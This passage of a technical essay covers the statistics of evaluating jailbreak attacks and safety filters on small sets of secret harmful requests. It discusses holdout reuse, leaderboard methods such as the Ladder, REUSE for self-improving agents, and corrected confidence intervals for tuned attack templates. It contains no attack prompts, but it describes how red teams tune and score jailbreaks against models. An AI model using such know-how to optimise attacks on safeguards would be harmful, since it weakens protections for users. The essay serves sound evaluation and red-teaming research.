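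A smaller threshold would catch more overfitting but weaken the protection, because ordinary sampling error would keep using up the budget. Adding more noise doesn't help either. With a budget of 5 and 100 requests, a guarantee of 22 points would require noise levels of about 45 points on each released rate and 180 points in each comparison, which would make the answers nearly random. Thresholdout may suit a benchmark with tens of thousands of prompts, but it is impractical for the common jailbreak sets.

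### Answering only "pass" or "fail"

A simpler method works better with small sets. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose reporting only whether a hypothesis passed a test on the held-out set, with the test fixed in advance. A red team might submit attacks to someone who replies "pass" if an attack succeeds on enough secret requests and "fail" otherwise. The team never sees a score, and it stops after an agreed number of passes.

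If the team stops at the first pass, adaptivity costs nothing. Every earlier answer was "fail", so the team could have written the same sequence of attacks in advance by imagining a failure each time. The tree of possible analyses shrinks to a single path, and the union bound needs to cover only the attacks on that path. If each test wrongly passes an attack with probability at most p, then over s submissions and up to k passes,

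P[ at least one wrong pass ] ≤ s^k · p.

Suppose the team wants to show that an attack works on more than half of all requests. For a single attack tested on 100 requests, 59 successes are enough at the 5% level. If the team may submit up to 100 attacks and stops at the first one that passes, the pass mark rises to 67. An attack with a true success rate of 70% would still pass about 78% of the time.

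The score needed to pass rises with the number of passes allowed, because the team learns something about the requests from each pass. The table shows how far an attack's score must exceed the claimed rate, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality for 100 submissions and a 5% chance of any wrong pass.

| Passes allowed | 100 requests | 410 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 25 points | 12 points |
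| 5 | 36 points | 18 points |

The method also works for defences. Zero successful attacks is weak evidence if the developer could revise the filter against the test prompts, but it is stronger evidence if the prompts are secret and the developer learns only "pass" or "fail". Suppose a filter passes only if it blocks all 100 secret prompts, and the developer may submit up to 100 versions. The chance that any version that lets through more than 7.3% of such prompts passes is then at most 5%.

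Nakkiran and Błasiok warn against releasing p-values, since an analyst could combine many weak results into one that looks strong, as in the vote between templates A and B. To publish a success rate for the attack that passed, a team needs to measure it on a separate set of requests.

SparseValidate, also by Dwork and colleagues, lets the team ask any yes-or-no question about the held-out set, such as "Is the success rate here at least 10 points below the rate on the tuning requests?" It limits the total number of questions and sets a smaller limit on "yes" answers. This suits a team that rarely overfits its tuning requests, while the Generic Holdout suits one that expects most of its attacks to fail.

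### The Ladder

Competitors usually want to see a score, and Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to provide one. Applied to attacks, it compares each new success rate with the best released so far. If the new rate is higher by more than a set step, the Ladder releases it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, and the team learns only that the new attack wasn't clearly better.

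Blum and Hardt also give a version that computes the step from the data. The step is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two attacks' results on each request and n is the number of requests. For two independent attacks that each work half the time, the step is 7 percentage points on 100 requests and 3.5 on 410. It corresponds to a significance level of about 15%, but Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because it doesn't account for adaptivity or the number of comparisons.

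They tested this version with a majority vote of random guesses on 4,000 hidden labels. With nearly exact scores, as on Kaggle, the vote appeared much better than chance. With the Ladder, the error was no larger than expected from picking the best random guess. Few guesses set a record (about five in a hundred, even without a minimum step), which left little information for the vote to use.

The Ladder doesn't remove ordinary selection bias, and its theoretical guarantee is weak on small test sets. For 36 submissions and 95% confidence, even the best step size gives a margin of error of about 70 percentage points on 100 requests and 14 percentage points on 10,000.

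In practice, the restriction need not hurt competitors much. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest with 3,600 public test items, and the Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's. With only 100 requests, the step would be larger and would hide many more real improvements.

### A testing service for red teams

An organisation could offer either the Generic Holdout or the Ladder as a service, keeping the requests secret, running each submitted attack itself and returning only the answer the method permits. It could use the Generic Holdout to certify that an attack exceeds some success rate, and the Ladder to maintain a public ranking. Hardt also suggests using the Ladder for a company's internal benchmarks, which would suit a developer who retests a defence after every change.

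Such a service couldn't return results for individual requests, because a single list of successes and failures can be enough to fit an attack perfectly to the test set, as with templates A and B. It would also have to keep the responses secret, because they usually reveal the request. Red teams would lose their best source of ideas, so they would need a separate tuning set with full feedback.

Attacks that search for a new prompt on each request are harder to accommodate. The search needs access to the request and the target model's responses, so the whole attack program would have to run inside the service and delete the information it gained before the next submission.

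Releasing results for each hazard category would also weaken the protection. When Allouah and Duchi attacked language model benchmarks that released only the best overall score so far, the best score on the reused questions differed from the held-out result by up to 4.1 points in 90% of trials, averaged over four benchmarks. When the benchmarks released detailed results for several criteria, the difference rose to 8.4 points. They propose a Frontier Ladder, which uses noise and updates its results only when a submission clearly improves the best score under some weighting of the criteria.

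According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set size that the Ladder needs for a given accuracy also grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Red teams that shared their results would cause the same problem.

### A recent version for self-improving agents

The most developed recent use of restricted feedback is REUSE, a method that *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score best. REUSE tests each new version against the current one on the same hidden items and tells the agent only which version REUSE keeps.

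REUSE counts the items on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of these on average, so an exact sign test gives the probability of a result this good by chance. REUSE divides a total error allowance α among all the comparisons that could arise. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets

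α / [ t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) ],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which the p changes occurred. This is the union bound over the tree of possible analyses again, but the tree is much smaller than one with a branch for every possible score.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on classifying forest types, with 200 rounds, eight candidates per round and 30 runs. The table gives results for a test set of 2,000 items. A change counts as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate items.

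| Rule for accepting changes | Changes accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it improves the score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| Divide 5% equally among all 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

REUSE matched the first rule's final performance and accepted no false changes. It probably beat the equal division because it uses more of its error allowance early, when large improvements are easier to find. Its threshold in the first round is 25 times as lenient. The experiment doesn't show that adaptive reuse caused the false changes, because the equal division ignores adaptivity and also accepted none.

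The method would have little statistical power on a test set of 100 harmful requests. With one candidate per round and α = 5%, a new attack in the first round would have to succeed on at least 8 requests that the old one missed, and still succeed on all those the old one didn't miss, to be accepted. By round 36, after three accepted changes, it would have to gain at least 33 requests without losing any. A developer could detect a large improvement but not the usual gain of a few percentage points.

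### Intervals for every variant tried

A team that has already run its 36 versions on 100 requests can't restrict the feedback any more. If it wrote all of them in advance, it can still correct the winner's score. The simplest correction is a set of simultaneous intervals, wide enough that all 36 are right at once with 95% probability. They then also cover the winner, whichever version that is. For lower limits based on Hoeffding's inequality, the margin is

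√( ln(36 / 0.05) / (2 · 100) ) ≈ 0.18.

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that its winning version, which scored 61%, has a true success rate of at least 43%. This bound holds even if the versions' scores are not independent. A normal approximation would reduce the margin from 18 points to about 15, and with 410 requests the Hoeffding margin would be 9 points.

The number of versions must include those the team abandoned or forgot to mention. The margin grows slowly with this number, so a team with poor records can use a generous upper limit. Even with 1,000 versions, the margin is only 22 points.

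Counting every version equally makes the margin wider than necessary if most of them had no chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces a "zoom correction" that focuses on the versions that could plausibly have won. In its simplest form, it drops a version from the count if its score is more than four margins below the winner's, which uses a small part of the error allowance. In the published grid of 36 bijection-learning settings, 20 scored 2% or less and would drop out, but the two-sided margin would shrink only from 19 points to 18 because 100 requests are too few to exclude the rest.

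The gain can be larger with more data. On Chatbot Arena, Zrnic and Fithian looked for the models that could plausibly have the highest true win rate. Ordinary simultaneous intervals left nine candidates, and the zoom correction left six.

### Conditioning on the win

Conditional inference instead measures how surprising the winner's score is, given that it had to beat the runner-up's to be selected. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a rule for independent results. To show at the 5% level that the winner's true rate exceeds some value, the winner's p-value must be at most 5% of the runner-up's.

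Conditional intervals work well when there is a clear winner. If the best setting scored 81% on 100 requests and the next best 70%, the lower limit for the winner would be about 73%, the same as with no correction. But in the actual grid the runner-up scored 80%, and any winner had to score at least that much, so a score of 81% is weak evidence that the setting is good. If the two results were independent, the conditional lower limit would be below 20%, compared with 63% from simultaneous intervals. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that one common type of conditional interval has infinite expected length.

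Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey fixed this problem with a hybrid method. They first use a small part of the error allowance to construct simultaneous intervals, then condition on both the winning variant having won and its true value lying inside its interval. With a tenth of the allowance used for the first step, the lower limit in this example couldn't fall below about 60%. The method assumes roughly normal scores with correlations that are known or can be estimated, so a team would need the results of every variant on every request. Zrnic and Fithian found that it was usually the most powerful choice when those conditions hold.

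Zrnic and Fithian also describe adding randomness to the selection. The team then picks a slightly worse attack on average but gets a narrower confidence interval.

None of these intervals can give a clear ranking when scores are nearly tied. In *SOTA or Luck?*, correcting the top score on language model leaderboards reduced its inflation, but near-tied models remained hard to rank.

### Splitting the saved results

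A team with saved results for each request can also pick the best variant on a random half of the requests, score it on the other half, and average the scores over many such splits. SIREN, the method for tuned prompts proposed in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, works this way and calculates intervals that account for the selection. It requires a fixed shortlist of variants that was written without using the evaluation items. The 36 prewritten versions meet this requirement, so the team could apply the method without sending another prompt. A template that the team revised after reading failures on the same requests does not, because both halves of every split have already influenced it.

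The selection rule also affects what the estimate means. In the main experiments, SIREN weighted each prompt in proportion to the exponential of its score instead of picking the best one. For scores between 39% and 61%, the largest weight would be only 1.25 times the smallest. The estimate would then apply to an attacker who picks almost at random from the 36 versions. A team that plans to use its best version would need a setting that gives the top scores much more weight.

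### Tests that allow constant checking

Anytime-valid tests let researchers check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they choose. One such test is a series of bets. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a finished attack works on more than half of all requests. She starts with 1 unit and multiplies her total by 1.4 after each success and by 0.6 after each failure. If the true success rate is 50% or less, her total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, she can stop and conclude that the attack works on more than half of requests. An attack with a true rate of 70% takes about 40 new requests on average to get there.

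This solves the problem of a flexible stopping rule, which is one of the forking paths in red-team evaluations, but it doesn't make it safe to reuse old requests. After one run of template A, a developer can write a rule that uses B wherever A failed. The rule's true success rate is 50%, but it succeeds on all of the same 100 requests, and betting on it turns 1 unit into more than 400 trillion. The guarantee fails because the developer knew the outcome of every bet before placing it.

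Researchers working on self-improving agents have recently recognised this limit. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides an error allowance among candidate updates, but its guarantee holds only if the developers freeze each candidate before collecting a fresh sample. Sun and colleagues likewise criticise earlier methods for applying sequential tests to a reused benchmark.

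### What a log can and can't repair

All of the corrections depend on good records, but even a perfect log isn't enough to correct the results of an open-ended adaptive search. The log lists only the attacks a team tried, while the error also depends on the attacks the team would have written if the scores had been different. In the voting example, simultaneous intervals over every recorded attack would not have protected the evaluator from this error.

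| Method | Records needed | Valid after adaptive tuning on the same requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous intervals | An upper limit on the number of variants | No |
| Zoom correction | The score of every variant | No |
| Hybrid inference | Every variant's result on every request | No |
| Repeated splitting | Every shortlisted variant's result on every request | No |
| Anytime-valid test | Every attack tested and its results in order | No |
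| Generic Holdout, Ladder or REUSE | Every submission and every answer | Yes, if the requests were secret from the start and the team saw only the permitted answers |
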